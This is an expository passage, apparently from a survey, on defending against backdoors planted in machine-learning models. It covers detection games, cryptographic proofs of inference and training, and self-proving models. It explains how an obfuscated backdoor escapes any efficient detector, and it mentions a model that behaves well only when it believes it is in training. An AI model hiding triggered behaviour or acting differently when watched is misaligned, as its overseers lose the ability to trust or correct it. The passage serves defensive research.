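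For the bank, the linear result is mainly a proof of principle. If repayment were close to a linear function of 100 inputs, the bank could fit that function itself from a modest number of past loans and would not need Snoogle. Outsourcing is useful when the labels are complicated, and nobody has shown that complicated real labels have the required structure. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

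### Checking one input as it arrives

Perhaps the bank doesn't need a corrected answer, only a warning that the application in front of it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game. It is played over a known class of yes-or-no functions, such as all linear classifiers:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f* from the class.
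2. Chance draws a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* at *x*\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender has white-box access and can also see the labels that the function it received assigns to random inputs.

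The trigger *x*\* is drawn after the attacker chooses the honest function *f* and before it chooses the backdoored function *f*\*, so that the attacker cannot reverse the roles of the two functions. Consider the functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew *x*\* in advance could choose an *f* that outputs 1 at *x*\* and an *f*\* that outputs 1 at a random place instead. Whether the defender received *f* or *f*\*, it would see a function with its 1 at a random place and an unrelated random input, so it could only guess which function it had.

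With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any four points in all sixteen. With 100 input variables, the dimension is 101. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible confidence is 1 minus a constant times ε × VC dimension, or one half if that is larger. The defender therefore almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

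The defender can win by relearning the suspect function without using its answer on the input in question. The defender draws *m* random inputs, where *m* is about 1/(5ε), labels them with the suspect function, and predicts the label of the input in question from those examples alone. Each batch has at most about a one-in-five chance of containing any input where *f*\* and *f* differ. The defender repeats this with fresh batches, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's answer. For the linear classifier with 100 inputs and ε = 10^−6, each batch has about 200,000 examples, and the defender loses about 0.15% of the time.

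A rare trigger is harder to find by querying but easier to recognise when it appears as an input, because the relearned functions are less likely to have been trained on a corrupted label. If ε is as large as 1 divided by the VC dimension, the defence fails. The attacker can choose a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, make the distribution uniform over that set, and flip only the label of *x*\*. Since *f*\* is as ordinary a member of the class as *f*, relearning gives the defender no reason to prefer one label to the other.

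### Defence with limited computing time

The general prediction method takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead, so efficient learnability implies efficient defence. This helps the bank little, because theorems show that small neural networks can be hard to learn.

A class of functions can sometimes be defended against backdoors even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. Christiano and colleagues construct such a class from random-looking functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker cannot choose a valid backdoored function, because every other function in the class differs from *f* on far too many inputs. They call a variant of this example "somewhat contrived" and would like a natural one, for which short logical formulas are a candidate.

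If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of polynomial size. The proof uses a pseudorandom function with a key that the attacker can "puncture" at a chosen input. A punctured key computes the function everywhere else, but does not help predict its value at that input. The honest circuit is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with an ordinary key. The backdoored circuit is also obfuscated, but it contains a key punctured at *x*\* and a stored wrong answer for *x*\*.

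A circuit that stores the punctured key and the right answer computes the same function as the honest circuit, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. This circuit differs from the backdoored one in a single stored bit, and nobody who has only the punctured key can efficiently tell which value of that bit is right. The defender therefore cannot do noticeably better than guessing, even with the whole circuit and the trigger. If the defender also had the original key, it could compute the right answer and catch the attacker.

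Decision trees allow a much better defence when the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. A decision tree tests one bit at a time and gives its answer when it reaches a leaf. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth *k* with probability 2^−*k*. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−60. If *x*\* reaches a leaf at depth *k* in the honest tree and at depth *k*\* in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths. Those inputs make up at least 2^−(*k*+*k*\*) of the total, so *k* + *k*\* must be at least 60.

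The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. Since the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, a random input does this in an honest tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2^−30, or about one in a million. If *x*\* reaches a leaf shallower than depth 30 in the backdoored tree, it must reach one deeper than 30 in the honest tree, which is just as unlikely. The check takes one evaluation of the tree and no training.

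Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computed its answer. An analogous check on a logical formula would look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. But Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple honest one on a single input, even though each of its gates receives every combination with probability at least 1/8. The defender would have to rewrite the formula before the check could find an unusual combination.

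### What the two models assume

Secure mitigation and ε-defendability appeared within months of each other and make nearly opposite assumptions.

| | Secure mitigation | ε-defendability |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data distribution and true labels | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input under attack | The attacker | Chance |
| True labels | May contain noise, but must be close to a structured function | Match a function in the class exactly |
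| Defender's examples | Trusted labels, in some constructions | Labels from the suspect function only |
| Defender's access | Black-box | White-box |
| Defender's task | Give an accurate answer that a backdoor cannot noticeably influence | Decide whether the function's answer on this input has changed |

The mitigation setting describes Snoogle's loan scheme better than the detection setting does, because Snoogle designs its triggers instead of drawing them at random. A relearned classifier is accurate on average, but Snoogle could look for triggers that the classifier gets wrong. Assuming random triggers is therefore a real weakness of the detection theorems, though they cover far more kinds of function than the mitigation theorems do.

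Christiano and colleagues are concerned with a different threat, a model that learns during ordinary training to behave well only when it appears to be in training. They consider their game an imperfect analogy for this threat because nothing forces such a model to misbehave on a randomly chosen input. They also doubt that relearning would help, since the same kind of learning produced the bad behaviour. A mechanistic defence might transfer better if it could identify the mechanism by which the model infers that it is in training, but few examples of mechanistic defences exist.

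### When correction is possible but detection is not

For classifiers, correcting answers and detecting attacks are nearly equivalent, provided the trainer is honest. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove this for attackers who see the finished model and then choose inputs to fool it. A defender who can detect attacks can return the model's answer unless it detects one, and a defender who can correct answers can flag an attack whenever the corrected answer differs from the model's. The second method requires each question to have only one right answer. Two good language models will usually answer the same prompt differently, so disagreement between them is not evidence of an attack.

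Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task where one of the two abilities is possible without the other. Its questions have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to a question at level *k* is itself a question about √*k* levels higher. A model trained on *K* examples can answer questions up to about level *K*. An attacker starts with an easy question and feeds each answer back to the model as the next question. After on the order of √*K* rounds, the model receives a question it cannot answer.

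Half of the ordinary questions are encrypted, which hides their level. The attacker encrypts the hard question too, so no efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary one, even with many more examples than the trainer had. But a defender can answer it by drawing about √*K* fresh examples and computing on the encrypted question without decrypting it. If the model took a million examples to train, about a thousand more would be enough, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools are secure, including a form of encryption that allows this kind of computation.

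The result does not directly help the bank, because Gluch and Goldwasser assume that the trainer is honest. They say it is unclear whether correction and detection remain equivalent for classifiers when the trainer may have planted a backdoor. Checking programs placed around a model also have limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

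## Interactive proofs about a finished model

In the defences described so far, Snoogle does nothing after delivering the model, but the bank could also require Snoogle to answer questions about it. An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a prover tries to convince a verifier, who has less time or data, that a claim is true. Besides soundness, the protocol needs completeness, meaning that an honest prover nearly always succeeds. A verifier can get useful help from a prover it distrusts because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and because the prover cannot predict the verifier's random choices.

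### Is this the best model of its kind?

Suppose Snoogle's classifier is wrong about 15% of the bank's held-back applications. The bank can measure that figure unaided, but cannot tell whether Snoogle did poor work or whether repayment is so unpredictable that no similar classifier does better. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, defined PAC verification to settle this. Fix a class *H* of classifiers, and let *L*(*h*) be the error rate of a classifier *h* and *L*(*H*) the lowest error rate in the class. At the end of the exchange, the verifier either rejects or outputs a classifier. For every data distribution and every choice of ε and δ, two things must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

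- With the honest prover, the verifier outputs an *h* with *L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*H*) + ε.
- With any other prover, even one with unlimited computing time, the verifier either rejects or outputs such an *h*.

The verifier and the honest prover must both be efficient, and the protocol is useful only if the verifier needs less data than a learner would, or data that is easier to obtain. A proof that training was carried out as specified would not guarantee that the finished model performs well, because the training data could be skewed.

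The hard part is convincing the bank that *L*(*H*) is not much lower than Snoogle says. For example, each rule in *H* might approve everyone whose income is above some cut-off. Suppose 12% of applicants earn less than 30,000 and would repay, and another 12% earn more than 30,000 and would default. Any cut-off above 30,000 wrongly refuses the whole first group, and any cut-off below it wrongly approves the whole second group, so every cut-off is wrong about at least 12% of applicants. Snoogle only has to name the two groups, and the bank can check their sizes on a few hundred cases. A cut-off at exactly 30,000 is wrong about both groups, or 24% of applicants, so the bank knows that this cut-off's error is at most twice the lowest possible.

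If the rule has a separate cut-off in each of *d* districts, learning good cut-offs takes on the order of *d* examples. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues prove that a verifier can check the cut-offs with about √*d* examples if it tolerates up to twice the lowest possible error. The saving comes from the prover, because a learner working alone needs about *d* examples even with the same tolerance.

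*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives a later protocol that removes the factor of two for one class. The prover sends a table of the whole distribution, divided into about *d*/ε cells. In the loan example, the table would list how many applicants in each district and income band repay. The verifier can work out the lowest error from the table, so it only has to test whether the table is accurate.

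That test needs little data because it can count matching pairs in a sample. Suppose the table lists 10,000 equally common kinds of applicant. If the table is accurate, a random sample of 1,000 applicants will contain about 50 pairs of the same kind. If half of the listed kinds do not exist and the rest are twice as common, the sample will contain about 100. The bank can notice the difference after seeing at most a tenth of the listed kinds.

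The later protocol uses on the order of √*d*/ε^2.5 examples. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 when *d* = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, compared with a million for learning. Shafer also gives a lower bound of order √*d*/ε² for every class of VC dimension *d*. For the same values, this bound is 10,000 examples, so no protocol can save much more than this one does.

For some classes, a verifier needs as many examples as a learner, up to a logarithmic factor. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues construct one in which every classifier labels exactly half of a large set of items 0 and the other half 1. Suppose the true label is always 1, but some items are more common than others. The best classifier is the one that assigns 0 to the rarest items, so the verifier has to know which items are rare. With a million items, a verifier who draws far fewer than 1,000 examples will hardly ever see the same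 item twice, so the sample will look much the same whichever items are rare. This lower bound applies to protocols that must output a member of the class, whatever data the prover has.

A prover can also make up for a verifier's limited access to data. Suppose a laboratory can measure any compound it chooses, while its client has measurements of random compounds only. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm for finding a function's parities needs chosen queries, which the client cannot make. In a protocol from the same paper, the client runs the algorithm and asks the laboratory to answer its queries, but arranges them so that it already knows the answers to a random few, and the laboratory cannot tell which. If the laboratory lies about a tenth of the queries, it has a probability of about 0.00003 of passing 100 such checks. The client then estimates the weight of each parity from its own samples.

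This protocol requires uniformly distributed inputs and a function made of few parities. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) improves it and adds protocols for other classes of functions, including those that depend on only a few of their inputs.

A prover with many customers would have to repeat these conversations with each of them. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces the conversation with a published certificate that each customer can check against its own data. The method covers learning algorithms that, like gradient descent, use data only to estimate averages and use each estimate to choose the next average. A learner that estimates *k* averages this way needs about √*k* examples, because choosing averages based on earlier estimates tends to fit chance patterns in the data.

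The certificate lists all *k* answers. A customer reruns the algorithm on those answers to learn every question before using its own data, so it can check all the answers on one sample. If the answers are fractions between 0 and 1, a standard bound shows that about 3,500 examples are enough to check a million of them to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A thousand answers would require about 2,100 examples.

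The customer needs less data but not less computation, since rerunning the algorithm takes about as long as the original run. For a network with 100 million weights and 10,000 training steps, the certificate would also have to contain a trillion answers.

Neither PAC verification nor these certificates would expose Snoogle's signature backdoor, which hardly affects the average error.

### Proving a measurement on hidden weights

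Without revealing its weights, Snoogle can publish a commitment to them, receive a test set, and prove in zero knowledge that the committed model classifies 9,700 of 10,000 cases correctly, or that it approves 62% of one group and 58% of another. The commitment should come before the test set, because a trainer who sees the test set first can train on it. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) analyses fairness tests both when only the tester has the test data and when the model's creator knows it in advance.

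Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended this idea to questions about the training data. Their system, ZkAudit, has two stages:

1. The provider commits to a dataset, trains a model on it, and publishes a commitment to the final weights with a proof that this training produced them.
2. An auditor proposes any function *F* of the data and the weights. The provider computes *F* and publishes the result with a proof that it is correct for the committed data and weights.

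The proofs are zk-SNARKs, which are short, require no back-and-forth between the provider and the verifier, and reveal only the result. To make one, the provider must express the whole computation as equations between whole numbers. For example, to prove that 17/5 rounds to 3, the provider supplies 9 and proves that 2 × 17 + 5 = 2 × 5 × 3 + 9 and that 9 lies between 0 and 2 × 5 − 1. Earlier systems rounded down because that was simpler. Rounding to the nearest whole number raised the accuracy of three image classifiers by 10 to 11 percentage points.

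The first stage accounts for most of the cost. For MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the numbers. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. On three image datasets, models trained in this arithmetic came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary training. The table gives the cost of the audits that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried, at 2024 cloud prices.

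| What the audit measures | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| How highly a recommender ranks one item, to within 5 percentage points | Film ratings, 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | Film ratings, 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Whether any training image resembles a rights holder's work | 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
| The demographic make-up of the training set | 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
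| How the recommendations change when the inputs or training settings change | Film ratings, trained twice | $8,456 |

These are small models, and answering a question that requires a second training run costs hundreds of times as much as answering one about the finished recommender. Each proof is also only as informative as its *F*. The copyright audit compares features that a program extracts from each image, so it would miss a copy whose features looked different. ZkAudit also doesn't stop a provider from committing to poisoned data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that a complete audit needs separate evidence that the data are genuine.

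No efficient *F* can reliably report a backdoor that is undetectable from the weights and the data.

### Tying the answers to the audited weights

If Snoogle runs the classifier on its own servers, it could pass an audit with one set of weights and answer the bank with another. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company that sells access to a language model could save money like this, including using a smaller model or coarser arithmetic, skipping layers, and substituting a cheaper hidden prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service could substitute another model, or an attacker could tamper with the reply on its way to the user. A proof of inference shows that the committed weights produced a given answer from a given input. If the audit used the same commitment, the audit's results apply to the model that gave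 the answer.

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, and a proof can check a product without repeating the multiplication. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses the following method. Suppose *X* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *W* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover says that their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Once the prover has committed to all three matrices, a random number *z* turns the product into a single value. For *z* = 10 this is

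19 + 22 × 10 + 43 × 100 + 50 × 1,000 = 54,539.

The columns of *X* and the rows of *W* must give the same value:

(1 + 3 × 100)(5 + 6 × 10) + (2 + 4 × 100)(7 + 8 × 10) = 54,539.

If any entry of the product were wrong, the two sides would be different polynomials in *z* of degree at most 3, so they could agree for at most three values of *z*. Since *z* comes from an enormous range, a false product almost never passes. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the check takes on the order of two million steps instead of a billion.

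By late 2026, several groups had produced proofs that a whole language model had computed its output correctly. The table compares four systems, which ran on different hardware. A token is a word or part of a word.

| System | Model and number of parameters | Proving time | Proof size | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388.3 s | 183 kB | One run of the model |
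| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | Every token of a reply |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | By default, one token |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450.2 s | 8 MiB | A random sample of the computation |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes the second system and gives the figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November. Llama 4 Maverick is the largest model in this comparison, though it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token. Wang designed a system to handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The system proves small pieces of each matrix product and merges the proofs.

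Proving a model's output still takes much more computation than producing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, and a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but its default proof covers only the model's most likely next token after a stretch of text. It does not check the random sampling that most chatbots use to choose words.

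Sable and FlashProve prove statements about a whole-number version of the model. Floating-point results depend on the order in which hardware adds numbers, so the same weights and input can give slightly different answers on different runs. The provider must therefore serve the whole-number version, and an auditor should test that version too. Sable's version gives the same most likely next token as the original model at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text, although its scores on two benchmarks fell by less than two percentage points for the two Qwen3 models tested.

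FlashProve-Next leaves the served model unchanged and checks random parts of its floating-point calculation, allowing for rounding error. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply and still pass. Song designed the system to catch providers who cut costs, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider who has done the full computation. Someone who wanted to reverse a few loan decisions would make changes of this kind.

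*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request, where the auditor wants evidence that others can check later. For a continuous stream of answers, it recommends proving only a sample, or using trusted hardware if the auditor trusts the chip's maker. None of these proofs would flag a triggered answer.

### Models that prove each answer

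A trigger is much less useful to an attacker if the model must also prove that its answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training models to do this. Someone first fixes a verification algorithm *V* for the task, which can question the model before accepting or rejecting its answer. The definition of a self-proving model, as Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan present it, makes two demands of different strength:

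- For inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the model convinces *V* with high probability that its answer is correct.
- For every input, *V* rejects a wrong answer with high probability, whatever the model says in its defence.

The second demand concerns *V* alone, so the user has to trust *V* but not the model or its trainer. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 might output 6 and the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. *V* checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that output 3 could not supply a matching equation, because every sum of whole multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

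There are two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the trainer collects conversations in which *V* accepted a correct answer and trains the model to imitate them, which requires a supply of proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own attempts and the trainer reinforces those that *V* accepts. This requires no existing proofs, but the model can't start learning until *V* accepts one of its attempts.

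A model that convinces *V* on 90% of inputs is less useful than one that convinces it on 99%, but no less safe as long as *V* is sound, because the user can discard every answer that *V* rejects. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list several practical methods related to verifier feedback, for tasks such as medical multiple-choice questions and robot control. One of them uses the language model itself, instead of a verifier, to judge the answers. This can improve a model on average, but it gives no guarantee against a model with a backdoor, since the judge may have the same backdoor.

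If *V* is sound, no backdoor Snoogle plants can get a wrong answer accepted, except with small probability. A backdoor could still make the model fail to produce a proof, which the user would notice. It could also determine which answer the model gives when *V* would accept more than one. For example, if *V* checks only that a program sorts a list, the model could return a program that sorts the list and also sends a copy to Snoogle.

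## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Snoogle's classifier cannot prove that each loan decision is right, but Snoogle can still prove how it made the weights. A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that committed weights result from running a stated training procedure on committed data. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, define it by treating training as a fixed function,

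model = *C*(data, coins),

where the coins are all the random numbers that training uses. The trainer publishes one commitment to the data and coins, another to the model, and a proof. Soundness means that no efficient trainer can get the bank to accept a model other than *C*(data, coins), except with negligible probability. The proof must reveal nothing about the data or the model, and it must be much shorter than the computation.

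### Turning a training step into whole numbers

Snoogle starts by committing to the past applications, the initial weights and the coins. The coins also determine the order in which training uses the applications, so the proof has to show that each batch contains the right ones.

Proof systems do arithmetic on remainders after division by a large prime, which form a finite field. Snoogle therefore has to rewrite training, which normally uses fractions, as whole-number arithmetic. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0.5, the next example has input 0.6 and right answer 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The model multiplies the weight by the input to get 0.3, then adds one half to get a prediction of 0.8. Garg and colleagues use this straight line, cut off at 0 and 1, in place of the usual S-shaped curve. The error is −0.2. Multiplying it by the input and the learning rate gives −0.012, and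 subtracting that from the old weight gives a new weight of 0.512.

In thousandths, the weight is 500 and the input is 600. Their product is 300,000, which Snoogle divides by 1,000 to get back to thousandths. The prediction is then 300 + 500 = 800 and the error is −200, which the field represents as the prime minus 200. Two more multiplications, each followed by a division by 1,000, give −120 and −12, and the new weight is 512. Each operation becomes an equation that the proof must cover. In a real network, most of the equations come from matrix products in the forward pass, which makes the predictions, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

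### The sum-check protocol

Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, and the sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a long sum with little arithmetic. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this protocol for the matrix products in the fine-tuning of language models.

Suppose a neuron has weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and inputs 5, 6, 7 and 8, and Snoogle claims that the weighted sum is 70. We number the four positions in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11 and call the two digits *x*₁ and *x*₂. The weights are the values of *W* = 1 + 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ at the four positions, and the inputs are the values of *V* = 5 + 2*x*₁ + *x*₂. Any list of numbers has a polynomial like this, in which no variable is squared. Arithmetic below is modulo 101.

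1. Snoogle adds up *W* × *V* over both values of *x*₂, leaving *x*₁ as an unknown *X*, and sends the result, *g*₁(*X*) = 17 + 28*X* + 8*X*².
2. The bank checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = 17 + 53 = 70. It then draws a random number, say 3, and computes *g*₁(3) = 173, which is 72 modulo 101.
3. Snoogle fixes *x*₁ at 3 and sends *g*₂(*X*) = 77 + 18*X* + *X*².
4. The bank checks that *g*₂(0) + *g*₂(1) = 77 + 96 = 173, which is again 72. It draws another random number, say 5, and computes *g*₂(5) = 192, or 91 modulo 101.
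5. The bank compares this with *W* × *V* at the point (3, 5), which is 12 × 16 = 192, or 91.

If Snoogle had claimed 71, it would have had to send a false *g*₁ to pass the first check. The false *g*₁ and the true one are different quadratics, so they agree at no more than two points. For at least 99 of the 101 random numbers the bank could pick, Snoogle would therefore have to prove another false claim in the next round. Over both rounds, its chance of passing with a false claim is at most 4 in 101. With a 256-bit prime in place of 101, that chance is negligible.

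A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds, because each round removes one binary digit. At the end, the bank needs the values of *W* and *V* at a single random point. Snoogle supplies them and proves that they match the commitments. In the basic protocol, these values reveal a little about the weights, so zero-knowledge versions mask them.

Rounding and ReLU are not sums of products. For these, Snoogle uses a public table of all the permitted pairs of input and output, and proves that every pair in its computation appears in the table. If we give each pair a number, the proof compares two sums of fractions at a random β. Suppose Snoogle used pair 2 twice and pair 5 once. It reports these counts, and the bank checks that

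1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5) = 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5).

If Snoogle had used a pair that is not in the table, say number 9, the left side would contain 1/(β + 9), and no choice of counts would make the two sides equal except by luck.

### Chaining the steps

A training run may have many thousands of steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that combines the proofs for these steps recursively so that the bank does not have to check each one. At step 2, Snoogle proves three facts together: that it started from the weights it committed to after step 1, that it carried out step 2 correctly, and that the proof for step 1 passes the bank's check. It can prove the last fact because checking a proof is itself a short computation. Snoogle replaces the bank's random numbers with the output of a hash function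 applied to its own messages, so the bank does not need to send it anything during the proof. The proof for step 3 covers the proof for step 2 in the same way, and so on.

The last proof therefore covers the whole run. Its size and checking time do not depend on the number of steps, which Snoogle does not have to fix in advance. The bank checks this one proof and confirms that the weights it received match the final commitment.

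### What the systems cost

Garg and colleagues tested their protocol on logistic regression, a model with one weight per input, using 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Ordinary training took about 1 second, and the same training in a 128-bit field took 11.5 seconds. The proof took 518 seconds plus 3,690 seconds of checks on the data, so proving was about 4,200 times slower than ordinary training, not counting a preparatory phase that the researchers did not time. Snoogle could reuse the data checks when training another model on the same records. The bank would need about 27 seconds to check the proof, which is longer than the training took, so in this case the proof lets Snoogle keep its data secret but does not save the bank any work.

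Kaizen proves the training of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Running one training step on 16 images ordinarily takes a fraction of a second, but proving it takes 22 minutes. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take five months. A later comparison gives 882 seconds per step plus 218 seconds for commitments. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves training steps of a 12-million-parameter recurrent network, which reads text one symbol at a time. Each step takes 70.1 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take eight days.

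For language models, researchers have proved fine-tuning rather than full training. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, timed Liao and colleagues' prover, now called VeriLoRA, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving one step took 38 seconds for a 64-token input and 253 seconds for a 2,048-token input. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for 2,048 tokens, depending on the size of the added matrices. The final proof is 4.1 MB and takes 181 milliseconds to check.

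*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, February 2026) presents a protocol for proving that a model was trained with XGBoost, a method that suits the bank better. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and financial firms use it widely for tabular data. The protocol checks that every split in the finished trees was the best available, without repeating the training, and it can check many trees in parallel. In a test on credit-card default records, proving 100 trees took 22 minutes over a fast local network, whereas XGBoost normally trains on data of this size in seconds. The bank must also stay online throughout and exchange 61 GB with Snoogle, and the protocol leaves no short proof for anyone else to check.

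*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reaches models of over a billion parameters by instead proving how well a committed model, whose weights stay hidden, predicts texts that the auditor picks after the commitment. Since the proof covers a single evaluation, the time it takes does not depend on the length of training. For four models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, it takes 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens, a total added up from separate tests of each type of operation. Despite the system's name, the proof does not establish how the model was trained.

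| System | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Compared with ordinary computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression protocol, 2023 | A whole run, 1,024 weights | 70 min | Under 350 MB | 27 s | About 4,200 times slower |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 22 min per step | 1.36 MB | 0.10 s | Over 1,000 times slower (estimate) |
| SUMMER, 2025 | Recurrent network, 12 million parameters | 70 s per step | 165 kB | 0.02 s | Not reported |
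| VeriLoRA, 2025 | Fine-tuning a model of 7 billion parameters | 38–253 s per step | Not reported | 12–40 s | 1,000 to 11,100 times slower |
| ZKBoost, 2026 | A whole run, 100 trees | 19–53 min | None; 52–154 GB exchanged | Online throughout | Hundreds of times slower or more (estimate) |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | One evaluation, 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB | Under 0.5 s | Does not prove training |

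Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving training takes so much time and memory. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of the 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the prover can run on one chip only because it works through the layers one at a time. Optimizing the software will not necessarily make a prover much faster. When Xia and colleagues made four successive changes meant to speed up another prover, some slowed it down, and the total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

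### The gap to a frontier training run

The VeriLoRA measurements allow a rough estimate of the overhead of proving a training step for the largest models. Xia and colleagues put it at 5,000 to 11,100 times the ordinary step, but the VeriLoRA paper reported only about 1,000 times. The lower figure seems more plausible. Taking 2,048 tokens forward and backward through 7 billion weights requires roughly 6 × 10^13 operations, and the chip in these tests can do at most about 3 × 10^14 per second. An ordinary step therefore takes nearly 0.2 seconds or longer, so a 253-second proof takes at most about 1,400 times as long.

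Suppose a frontier training run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. At 1,000 times the cost, the proof needs

10 million × 1,000 = 10 billion chip-days.

If proving takes 1,000 times as much computation as training, the same 100,000 chips would need 100,000 days, or about 270 years, to produce the proof. At 10,000 times, they would need about 2,700 years. Snoogle could prove different steps in parallel, but finishing within another 100 days would take 100 million chips even at 1,000 times. If provers became a thousand times faster, the proof would still take at least as much computation as the training.

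The estimate is crude because LoRA fine-tuning changes few weights, while full training changes all of them at every step. VeriLoRA commits to the fixed weights once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. In full training, the prover would have to commit to every weight again at each step, though a frontier run would spread that work over the millions of tokens in the step.

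### Floating-point training and exact proofs

A proof of training needs one right answer for each step, but ordinary training, like inference, uses floating-point numbers, whose sums depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. Melissaris and colleagues point out that results also vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding mode, so the same data and coins can lead to different weights.

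All the systems above avoid the problem by using whole-number arithmetic, which often reduces accuracy only slightly. The whole-number version of XGBoost came within 1 percentage point of the ordinary version in every test. But Snoogle has to use whole-number arithmetic from the start of training, because the proof does not apply to weights from an ordinary floating-point run.

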